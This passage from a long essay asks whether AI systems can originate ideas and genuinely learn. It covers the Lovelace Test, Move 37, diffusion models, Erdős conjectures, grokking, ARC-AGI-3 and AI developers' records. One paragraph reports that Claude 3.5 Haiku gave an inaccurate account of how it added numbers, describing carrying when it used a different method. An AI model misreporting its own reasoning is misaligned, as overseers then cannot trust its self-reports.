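3. Its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

Riedl reports the criticism that no machine could pass the test, because anyone able to build a machine could also explain its output, given enough time. Learning would not help, because the designer could work out what data the machine must have learned from.

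Whether the criticism is right depends on what "explain" means. If it means listing the program, the data and any random numbers and then rerunning every step, designers who keep records can explain anything a computer does. No machine that follows a program can then meet the third condition, and the test only restates the objector's first premise.

But explaining an output can also mean giving reasons for it that a person can follow, and the test is then too easy rather than impossible to pass. Large trained models meet the third condition all the time, since nobody can follow what billions of parameters do, and a badly tangled program that prints nonsense meets it too.

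Bringsjord told Vice that engineers "know exactly what to expect" from their systems. This was reasonable for programs like Brutus, which he and Ferrucci built by hand to write stories, but it is not true of today's trained models.

### Riedl's and Boden's criteria

Riedl's own version, Lovelace 2.0, tests what a machine can make on request, regardless of what its designer knows. An evaluator chooses a type of work and describes its requirements in ordinary language. Riedl's example is a request for a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy, and the girl he loves has to save the world with a talking cat as her helper. The machine passes if the evaluator agrees that the result is a story and meets every requirement. A referee rules out requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. Beauty is not a criterion, and the story only has to be as good as an unskilled amateur's.

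To compare machines, each evaluator starts with one requirement and adds another in each round until the machine fails. Riedl's formula averages the rounds in which the evaluators stop, so if three evaluators stop in rounds 4, 7 and 10, the machine scores 7. There is no pass mark. In 2014 Riedl knew of no story generator that could write stories to such requirements, but today's language models do so on request.

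The test shows little about whether a machine can originate anything, because the evaluator supplies the requirements, such as the aliens and the cat. The machine has to invent whatever the requirements leave open, but nobody scores what it invents. The test mostly measures how well a machine carries out an order, which Lovelace thought a machine could do.

Margaret Boden, the philosopher on whom Delacroix draws, counts an idea as creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024, *Creativity in AI*). *Human Creativity and AI* (Xie, 2025) mentions the long dispute over whether Newton or Leibniz invented calculus. If each man worked it out for himself, both were creative in Boden's first sense, whoever came first.

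Boden also describes three ways to reach a new idea, summarised in *Creativity and Machine Learning* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2021). People can combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. They can explore a space of ideas that their culture already defines, as a composer does when writing a new fugue. Or they can transform that space and have thoughts that were impossible before.

### Move 37

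Delacroix's example, move 37, came in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which experts thought would give the opponent too much territory. Its network for predicting human moves estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play there. The search chose the move anyway because it led to good positions in simulated play, and AlphaGo won the game.

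AlphaGo meets the first two conditions of the Lovelace Test, because it chose the move by a process that its developers could run again. The developers could say how often the search had tried the move and how highly the program rated the resulting positions, but not what about those positions made the ratings so high. AlphaGo therefore meets the third condition only if an explanation must be one that people can follow.

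Bringsjord rejects this argument in an interview, Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020). He concedes that the developers of "black boxes" could claim to meet his third condition. But he calls Go "intrinsically easy", because a known procedure would find perfect play given enough time and energy. A good novel would impress him more, since nobody has an algorithm for writing one.

This adds a requirement to the three conditions, and it would rule out too much. A program that lists every possible proof in order of length will eventually prove any theorem that has a proof, but mathematicians still originate proofs. Knowing that a procedure exists doesn't help a player if no computer could ever finish running it. Bringsjord does point to a real difference, though. A program can check who won a game of Go, but nobody can write a program that reliably checks whether a novel is good.

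AlphaGo would score almost nothing on Lovelace 2.0 because it cannot read a request. A program that wrote a dull story about a talking cat would easily outscore it, so the test is a poor measure of originality in a narrow field.

In Boden's terms, Move 37 was valuable, and the idea behind it seems to have been historically new. The position was new too, but most games of Go soon reach positions that nobody has seen before. AlphaGo explored the space of legal moves without changing it, though human professionals changed their ideas of good play after studying its games. Ismayilzada and colleagues describe a similar scale from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. It ranks a chess move unlike any earlier one above a mixture of known strategies but below the invention of chess. Move 37 belongs in the middle of this scale, since AlphaGo could not have invented Go.

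### How an image generator makes new pictures

Image generators produce pictures that nobody has drawn. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) give a detailed account of how a simple type of diffusion model does this. During training, a program adds more and more random noise to each picture, and a network learns to undo a little of it at each stage. To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

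A network that learned this task perfectly would never make anything new. At each step, it would calculate how likely each training picture was to be the original under the noise, and move the pixels towards the likely ones. Suppose each picture is a single pixel, either black (−1) or white (1), and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the pixel is at 0.2, white is about 5 times as likely as black to be the original, so the network moves the pixel towards white. At 0.5, white is about 55 times as likely, so the network favours white more strongly. The process speeds up until the picture exactly matches one from the training set.

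Real networks often produce pictures far from any they have seen, so they must fail at this task in a useful way. Kamb and Ganguli trace the failure to two inductive biases of convolutional networks, locality and equivariance. Locality means that the correction to each pixel depends only on a small patch around it, and equivariance means that the network treats a patch the same way wherever it lies. The network therefore pushes each patch towards similar patches from anywhere in any training picture, and distant parts of the new picture end up resembling different originals. The result is a mosaic in which every pixel matches the centre of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble.

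The smallest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and uses patches three pixels square. A perfect network could produce only those two pictures, but a local one can produce pictures in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Horizontal stripes at least two pixels thick always meet this condition, because at least six of the nine pixels in any patch match the one in the centre. A grid of 32 rows whose top edge joins its bottom edge allows 4,870,846 such arrangements, including the all-black and all-white pictures.

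Kamb and Ganguli wrote this theory as formulas that need no training. They had to fit only the size of the patches to the trained networks, and that size shrinks as the noise clears. They then gave the formulas and the networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. They used four collections of small pictures: handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and animals, and faces. For the better-predicted of two network designs, the formulas typically accounted for 90% to 96% of the variation in the pixels.

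The formulas also predicted some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages, each patch is less than about five pixels wide, so the correction in one part of the picture cannot depend on how many legs there are elsewhere.

The theory works less well for networks with self-attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other and is common in more powerful image generators. On 100 pictures from one such network, the formulas typically accounted for 77% of the variation, compared with 48% for a formula that can only copy training pictures. The network often seemed to have turned the predicted mosaic into a coherent object. Kamb and Ganguli do not yet have a theory of how it does this.

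For the simple networks, it is largely true that people supplied every piece of these mosaics. But nobody who supplied one black and one white square would say they had supplied almost five million striped pictures. In Boden's terms, the networks combine familiar material.

The theory also creates a problem for the Lovelace Test. If explaining means giving reasons that people can follow, these networks met the third condition until Kamb and Ganguli published their account, and then stopped meeting it, although their parameters had not changed. Whether a machine originated something can hardly depend on when someone explains how it did so.

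### Rating research ideas

Much human research also combines known ideas, so researchers have compared people's proposals with those of language models. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 specialists in language technology for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* Some wrote proposals, and others rated proposals without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The raters judged the model's ideas more novel and slightly less feasible. The difference in novelty was statistically significant: chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

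The same team then tested how the ideas worked in practice. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned proposal. People had written 19 of the proposals, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the results blind, on scales from 1 to 10.

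| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects this could be chance. Apart from novelty, the final differences are significant only if each of the 181 reviews is treated as independent evidence. The reviews aren't fully independent, because four or five reviewers read each paper.

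The novelty scores fell even though the proposed methods had not changed, which is a problem for testing originality by asking experts. The scores before and after the work were also only weakly related in most cases. Si and colleagues' first study therefore shows that a model could write proposals that looked novel, but not that its ideas were better. Neither study provides much evidence about the far stronger models of 2026.

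Rating ideas one at a time also misses repetition, since a model might suggest the same good idea to a thousand people. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore compares the range of a model's ideas with the range found in human papers. It also cites evidence that language models reviewing papers give novelty too little weight compared with experts, which makes them poor judges for this kind of test.

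Tests with art often measure whether a machine's work can pass for a person's, rather than whether it is original. Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, showed 46 students paintings by people and pictures from DALL-E 2, an image generator. In some conditions the students did no better than chance at telling them apart, and they liked the machine's pictures just as much. But OpenAI had already selected these pictures for its social media accounts, and one of them reworked Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss*. A perfect forgery would pass such a test without being original. Gajewska also describes an experiment in which people could not reliably tell a machine's poems from human ones when somebody had first chosen the machine's best attempts.

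### New results in mathematics

Mathematics offers a better test, because a proof is either valid or not, and an open problem has no known solution to copy. But a problem thought to be open may already have been solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of these problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions that he himself did not know about.

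*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) introduced a stricter test. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, all open in August, each of which would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. The models must prove or disprove them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human guidance.

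Of the five models tested, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any of the problems. It solved two, for $218 and $247. Astra had been able to spend almost twice as much as intended because its prices were not yet public, but the researchers counted only solutions that cost less than $300 at the real prices. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the test, says in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that Astra solved five in all when it had more attempts and larger budgets. The computing for all these attempts cost more than $220,000.

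One of the five is probably the oldest open problem that Erdős posed. In 1931, when he was 18, he asked how small the largest number can be in a set of whole numbers where every selection has a different total. With four numbers, doubling gives 1, 2, 4 and 8, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest number is smaller. With n numbers, doubling gives a largest number of half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had reduced this to about 22% of 2ⁿ, and Erdős conjectured that it could not fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for suitable large n, the fraction can be as small as anyone likes. Bloom found the argument more natural after restating it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

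People supplied the conjectures, the Lean statements of them, a library of existing Lean proofs, copies of 476,000 mathematics papers and the text that Astra had trained on, but not the new proofs. The results were not flukes, since Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, using what seem to be three different arguments.

Judging how new the ideas are is harder. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to a known method, which everybody had missed, may be enough to solve even a famous problem, and that experts can take a long time to tell whether this has happened. They think solutions to these problems probably contain important new ideas.

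OpenAI's own results are more numerous but harder to assess. In August 2026 the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and in October it shared 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the 68 conjectures, listed 17 as solved by 29 October, many of them in the October release. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances.

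Many of the 722 manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI says the rest could contain errors. Translating a proof into Lean can be a huge task. Epoch AI reports that an 18-page disproof of another Erdős conjecture, which OpenAI announced in May, took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that was not yet in Lean's library.

Even a Lean proof needs some human checking, because a mathematician must confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE explained when OpenAI announced its ten results. None of the ten had been peer reviewed at that point. An earlier system had settled nine formal statements of Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom found that these covered seven problems, only four of which it had unambiguously solved. Referees will need a long time to examine 722 manuscripts.

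A valid proof also does not show how much people helped. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and the number of attempts. Companies may not publish their prompts either, so outsiders cannot tell how far mathematicians guided the search. FrontierMath Erdős avoids these problems, which makes its two solutions better evidence of unaided originality than a much longer list of solutions from a company.

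### The enzyme dispute

Credit can be even harder to assign in laboratory science. In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen objected that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If the group is right, people supplied much of what was new, and Claude contributed whatever it added to their findings. That could still be important, since scientists often make discoveries by working out what other people's results mean. But the enzyme system would be the same whoever discovered it. To settle the dispute, someone would have to compare the group's unpublished results with what Claude was told and what it produced, including the dates.

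### What outputs cannot settle

Machines now meet the weakest standard of origination, which is to produce something their makers neither put in nor foresaw. DeepMind's engineers did not know move 37, and nobody at OpenAI had a proof of the conjectures in Bloom's list. The makers may have supplied the rules of Go or a library of mathematics, but these contained the results only in the weak sense in which the search program contained 81.

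Machines also meet several of Boden's criteria. Astra's proofs are valuable, and no one had found them before. Machines can also combine ideas and explore a space of ideas. There is no equally clear case of a machine transforming such a space, though Bloom and his colleagues may find one in the new proofs once they understand them better.

Other criteria need evidence beyond the output. Readers of a proof cannot tell from it whether the model had seen its main idea in training or whether a mathematician had hinted at it. Nor can they tell whether the machine intended anything, which some philosophers require for creativity. Ismayilzada and colleagues give Berys Gaut's example of someone who accidentally knocks over pots of paint and produces a beautiful, original picture. We would not call that person creative, even if the canvas were identical to an artist's.

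Boden doubts that science can settle whether a computer is *really* creative. Franceschelli and Musolesi quote her as calling the question partly a philosophical worry about meaning and partly "a disguised request for a moral political decision." Someone who thinks origination requires intention can therefore accept every proof Astra has written and still deny that it originated any of them, but that objection is no longer about what machines can do.

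A more practical limitation is that people chose the questions in all of these mathematical tests. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems, and that in much of mathematics finding the right question is the harder part. Even if a machine proved all 68 conjectures, that would not show it could come up with a conjecture worth proving.

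## Tests of whether machine learning is genuine learning

The models that proved open conjectures could do so only because they were trained, but some critics deny that training is learning. If the critics are right, nobody can let a machine learn its way to human-level intelligence, because what developers call machine learning is not learning.

### Definitions from loose to strict

Most developers rely on a definition of learning from a 1997 textbook by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?* (Kodelja, 2019) quotes the definition in full. A program learns if its performance at a class of tasks, by some measure, improves with some kind of experience. In the one-parameter program, the task is to predict y, the measure is the squared error, and the experience is the repeated example. The first pass cuts the squared error from 36 to 12.96, so the program learns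 by this definition.

Many textbooks and websites say that Samuel defined machine learning in 1959 as the study of how computers can learn "without being explicitly programmed". Kodelja points out that the quotation does not appear in the article they cite. Samuel wrote there that he was programming a computer to behave in ways that we would call learning in a person or an animal.

Mitchell's definition does not require the program to understand anything or the improvement to last, though psychologists often require learning to last. Michael Domjan, for example, defines learning as an enduring change in the mechanisms of behaviour that results from experience. *A Theory of Machine Learning* (Kim and Kang, 2024) proposes the looser condition that a machine learns a function when it successfully computes it, which, taken by itself, would mean that a pocket calculator has learned to add.

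### The argument that machines do not really learn

Selmer Bringsjord, who helped devise the Lovelace Test, wants a much stricter definition. He and three colleagues set it out in *Do Machine-Learning Machines Learn?* (2018), a chapter of *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2017*. They treat whatever a machine learns as a function that turns one whole number into another. Someone has "really learned" a function only if they can:

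1. answer test questions about its definition correctly, and prove the answers;
2. produce its value for every whole number, given unlimited time and paper;
3. prove that those values are correct.

The first condition originally required the learner to understand the definition. Bringsjord and colleagues replaced this requirement with a test because they found the idea of understanding too murky.

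One example is a pupil who comes home and says she has learned the factorial function, n!, which multiplies together the whole numbers from 1 to n. Her parents ask whether n! is always greater than n + (n + 1). It isn't, since 3! is 6 and 3 + 4 is 7. But n! is greater from n = 4 onwards, because it starts ahead there, at 24 against 9, and each increase of 1 in n at least doubles n! and adds only 2 to the sum. They also ask whether n! is even for every n above 1. It is, because 2 is always one of the numbers multiplied. A pupil who can prove such things has really learned the function.

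To show that machines do not learn in this sense, the four writers suppose that a neural network has really learned a function from examples. If no program can compute the function, the network cannot have learned it. If some program can, the network has learned to produce the right numbers, but without a definition or proofs, so it fails the conditions. They conclude that the network has not really learned the function in either case.

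The first case matters only if people can learn functions that no program can compute, as Bringsjord believes. He suggests the "busy beaver" function, which gives the largest number of 1s that a simple computing machine with n internal states can print before stopping. The second condition requires every value, and mathematicians have worked out the usual version of this function only up to five states, so nobody has shown that people meet that condition either.

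The second case contains a mistake. A formal version of the argument justifies its crucial step by "inspection", on the grounds that definitions of machine learning do not mention proofs. This shows that learning a function from examples does not by itself amount to real learning, but it does not rule out a trained machine that can give proofs, since a machine can have abilities that the definition does not mention.

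### Who would pass

Whether trained machines can meet the conditions is therefore a factual question. In 2018 the evidence favoured Bringsjord and colleagues, who wrote that no machine had these abilities or would have them in the remotely foreseeable future. Eight years later, language models write computer-checkable proofs of open conjectures, which are far harder than the exercises about factorials. A model can also write a short program for n! and a proof that the program is correct for every n, which would meet the second and third conditions together.

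The first condition is fair only if the examiner asks sensible questions, because nobody can answer every question about factorials. For example, n! + 1 is a perfect square when n is 4, 5 or 7, and mathematicians do not know whether it is for any other n. The chapter itself suggests asking a machine to show that the factorial of every number is even, which is false, since 1! is 1. But if the examiner asks what a good teacher would ask, the best models of 2026 almost certainly meet the condition for the factorial function.

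Most human learning would fail a test that requires proof. Children learn to walk, talk and recognise their grandparents without proving anything, and many adults who can calculate 5! could not prove a general fact about factorials. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that they are defining learning in mathematics and logic, where people have demanded proofs since Euclid. They review conditioning, imitation and other forms of learning that psychologists study, and conclude that hardly any count. When a critic objects that even toads can learn, they accept that no toad can learn a function in their sense. They take this as another sign that computer scientists have set the standard too low, because a toad could learn a function by the usual definition of machine learning.

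A definition of learning that excludes everything toads, dogs and toddlers learn describes only an advanced kind of learning. Kodelja makes this point and compares Bringsjord's view with that of philosophers of education who deny that conditioning is learning.

The demand for proof is meant to connect learning with knowledge. In *Learning Ex Nihilo*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2020) say that genuine learning must produce a belief that is true and that the learner can justify. They allow that a neural network may gain know-how, like that of someone who can ride a bicycle but cannot explain how. A model that writes a valid proof has fully justified its conclusion, but there is still dispute about whether it believes that conclusion.

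### Whether only minds can learn

The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor denies that machines can have beliefs or any other thoughts. In Mind Matters' *Can machines really learn?*, he imagines a mathematics book that a class shares. Its binding cracks where pupils open it most often, so it gradually starts to fall open at the chapters they need. A teacher can crack the binding at other chapters on purpose, or ask the bookbinder to use less glue so that the book "learns" faster. Egnor argues that nobody would say the book had really learned anything, and that machine learning works on the same principle and only looks different because it is more complicated.

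The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit replied two days later in *I Did Warn You* (2018). He pointed out that a book only stores information, while a computer also processes it by comparing values and choosing what to do next. He complained that Egnor had not defined "mind" or "learn". Egnor had said that training merely reinforces some outcomes and suppresses others; Shallit answered that human brains learn the same way. He also rejected the claim that only humans learn, noting that thousands of researchers study learning in animals.

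Egnor argued in two articles that machines do not learn. In Mind Matters' *Machines really can learn!*, he compared a computer to his childhood baseball glove, which slowly took on the shape of his hand and of the ball. The glove became a better tool, but only he learned to play baseball. In *Do either machines—or brains—really learn?*, Egnor (2018) defined a mind as the ability to have thoughts, which are always about something, whereas a rock or a pencil is not about anything. He defined knowledge as thought that corresponds to reality, and learning as gaining new knowledge. He added that brains do not learn either, since people learn by using their brains, just as they walk by using their legs.

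These definitions answer Shallit's complaint, but they do not support the main claim. Egnor says that only living things have minds but gives no reason why a machine could not have thoughts about the world. His point about brains does not support the claim either. If it is a mistake to credit a part with what the whole does, then a robot's processor does not learn, but the whole robot still might.

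Shallit is right that the book is a poor comparison, but a better reason than his is that the book can only fall open at pages where somebody has already opened it. The one-parameter program trains on x = 2 and can then give an answer for x = 10, which was not in its training data. Some networks go further and acquire a general method.

### How a network learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition and worked out the method the networks had learned. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Their clock had 113 hours, which gave 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add.

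In such experiments, researchers train the network on only some of the sums and test it on the rest. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the same clock, with about 3,830 sums for training and the other 8,939 for testing. A network typically first memorises the training sums and does badly on the test sums. Much later in training, it starts to get the test sums right too, often quite suddenly, a change researchers call grokking.

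Nanda and colleagues found that the trained networks turned each number into an angle and added the angles using trigonometry. The method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°. To add 9 and 5, the network starts with the cosine and sine of each angle:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 270° | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 150° | −0.866 | 0.5 |

It then uses two identities from school trigonometry:

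cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. To choose its answer, the network gives every hour c the score cos(a + b − c), using another identity of the same kind. The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock, which is opposite 2 o'clock.

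On a clock with 113 hours, the right answer scores 1 and the wrong answer next to it scores 0.998, so the two are hard to tell apart. The network separates them by using several clocks at once, each moving its hand a different distance per step. On a clock whose hand moves 28 places per step, the neighbouring answer scores only 0.01. The right answer scores 1 on every clock, so it has the highest total when the network adds the scores. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues' networks used between three and eight such clocks.

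The researchers checked their explanation by examining the network's parameters and deleting parts of its computation. They also found that the change was less sudden than it looked, because the trigonometric method had developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Performance on new sums jumped only when training removed those answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the switch to the penalty that training usually places on large parameters. One general method can produce confident answers with smaller parameters than memorising thousands of sums requires.

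Nobody programmed these networks to use trigonometry, but people chose the training settings, and the 2025 paper cites earlier work in which different settings led to quite different methods for the same task. The trigonometric method does appear in more than one network design. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to do modular addition with pictures came to rely on the same identities.

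Large language models have learned a trigonometric method of addition from ordinary training. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represented numbers as points on a helix, which is like a clock face stretched into a spring. The models added two numbers by combining their positions.

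In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is in the low 90s, and another calculates that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. It had learned the explanation from human writing and the method from practice. People also often misreport how they do things, but this result is a reason not to treat a model's account of itself as evidence of what it has learned.

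Lindsey's team could satisfactorily explain what the model was doing for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the traced methods may not be typical. But they do show that training produces some procedures that work on new cases, which is much closer to what we ordinarily mean by learning than a cracked binding is.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

A trained model may still be poor at learning something new. François Chollet, the critic of runaway self-improvement, made this central to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill alone is a bad measure, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is

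(skill gained × difficulty of the tasks) / (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks, where the difficulty depends on how far the tasks differ from anything in that knowledge and experience. If two programs reach the same standard at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after 44 million, the first is far more intelligent in this sense.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because Chollet measures knowledge and experience by a version of Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. He therefore designed puzzles that need little prior knowledge beyond such things as objects, counting and simple geometry, similar to the "core knowledge" that Spelke attributes to infants. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, the third version of his test, are small video games. A player sees a grid of coloured squares and can take a few kinds of action, but gets no instructions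 and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a program cannot do well just by trying everything.

People can solve every game in the test. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored below 1%. In July the foundation reported 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On 3 September it published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

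The two results come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game, records what has happened and carries out the model's chosen actions. The lower score comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which favours no company and so allows a fair comparison between models. The higher score comes from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage which information stays available to the model during a long game. This matters because a model whose parameters stay fixed can use what it has found out about a game only if the harness keeps that information available.

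OpenAI described the test as saturated, while The Next Web argued that the higher score came from the harness, not the model. The 99.9% score shows that a complete system can work out nearly all of these games, and the gap between that and 62.7% shows how much this depends on software for managing its memory. We don't separate people's memory from the rest of them when we test them, but this system's memory was designed by people.

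Neither figure fully measures intelligence in Chollet's sense. The test counts a system's actions within each game, but it cannot count the system's practice during training, and companies do not publish enough about their training data for outsiders to estimate it. Some of the rise since March may reflect practice on similar games. Even so, the results have removed a strong piece of evidence for the view that trained models cannot handle tasks they have not seen. The ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

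### Learning that lasts

Developers usually stop changing a model's parameters before they release it. Critics conclude that the released model no longer learns, even if its training was genuine learning.

A language model can learn from its prompt, the text it is given to work with. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a prompt containing a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

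Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed one way this can work in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). Suppose the prompt gives the example x = 2, y = 6 and then asks for y when x = 10. After its first pass, the one-parameter program has w at 1.2 and would predict 12. A simplified transformer layer can produce the same prediction without changing any parameters, by multiplying the new x by the old x, the old y and 0.1 (10 × 2 × 6 × 0.1 = 12). Further layers can bring the prediction closer to the right answer, 30. The researchers found that small trained networks behaved almost exactly like this, though others dispute whether large language models do.

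Improvement within a prompt is learning by Mitchell's definition but not by Domjan's, because it disappears when the conversation ends. Losing it is a practical problem under either definition. In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and writing notes for the next pupil, who has never played. Many AI products now store notes between conversations, which helps, but notes are a poor substitute for practice.

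The obvious remedy is to keep training the model, which researchers call continual learning. But new training tends to damage what the model already knows. This happens even with one parameter. If the program has learned to multiply by 3 and then trains on x = 2, y = 10, its parameter w changes from 3 to 5, and it can no longer multiply by 3. Large models have more capacity, but they still use the same parameters for many purposes.

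In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues measured how much a model forgets when it is taught new facts. Its score on general-knowledge questions fell by 89% after ordinary training and by 71% after a common method that trains only a small set of added parameters. When they changed only the memory slots that the new facts used much more than other text did, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

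In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported another approach in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They showed a model an example of a new skill in its prompt, then trained the same model to behave that way without the example. This turns what the model learns from a prompt into a lasting change. One model learned several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones. The result is encouraging, but a person learns far more than a few skills over years of varied experience in a job.

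Some deployed models keep learning from use. In 2025 the software company Cursor said it retrained the model behind its code suggestions several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. But Cursor's engineers had chosen a narrow task with a clear signal of success, and they built the system that used this signal to train the model.

A lack of lasting learning also does not rule out intelligence. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events, yet two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test. But he could not live independently, and a machine with the same disability could not learn a new profession.

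### Words and abilities

Kodelja concludes that whether machine learning is real learning depends on the definition of learning. A definition can settle whether the word applies, but it can't settle every dispute in which people use the word. If two people expect a machine to do exactly the same things and disagree only about whether to call it learning, they are not disagreeing about its abilities.

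Egnor and Shallit's dispute is mostly about what counts as learning. Egnor could watch a machine master every profession and still say that it had learned only metaphorically. Their disagreement about what minds are is serious, but Egnor's position gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at any particular task. Bringsjord and his colleagues combined a definition of learning with a prediction that machines would not be able to prove what they had learned. The prediction was wrong, though people can still accept or reject the definition.

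How much practice a machine needs and whether it can keep what it learns without losing something else are questions about its abilities, but the answers also affect how far it could get without people. As long as lasting improvement depends on separate training, somebody has to decide when to retrain the model, what to train it on and whether the new version is better.

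## What AI developers' records and expert surveys show

People at AI companies decide when to train a new model, what to train it on and whether to release it, but the companies' existing models now do much of the work in between. Company records show which parts of the work people have handed over and which they have kept, so they bear most directly on the claim that machines could not reach human-level intelligence without people. The companies made most of these measurements themselves. The main exception is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data.

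### Code and experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that engineers accepted into the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure may be slightly too low, because Anthropic cannot trace every line Claude wrote. It also does not measure who decided what the code should do. If an engineer describes a feature in two sentences and then reviews the 500 lines Claude writes for it, all 500 lines count as Claude's, even though the engineer chose their purpose.

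The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that the slow parts of a job limit the gain from speeding up the rest, which is known as Amdahl's law. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the project takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 of the old time, so the team finishes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing the code took no time, the team would finish only twice as fast. Anthropic has run into this limit because people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

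Anthropic also gives each new model the same small research task. The model must make code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These figures depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't imply that real training would run 52 times faster. But Claude is much better than a skilled person at this task, for which people set the goal and wrote the checks in advance.

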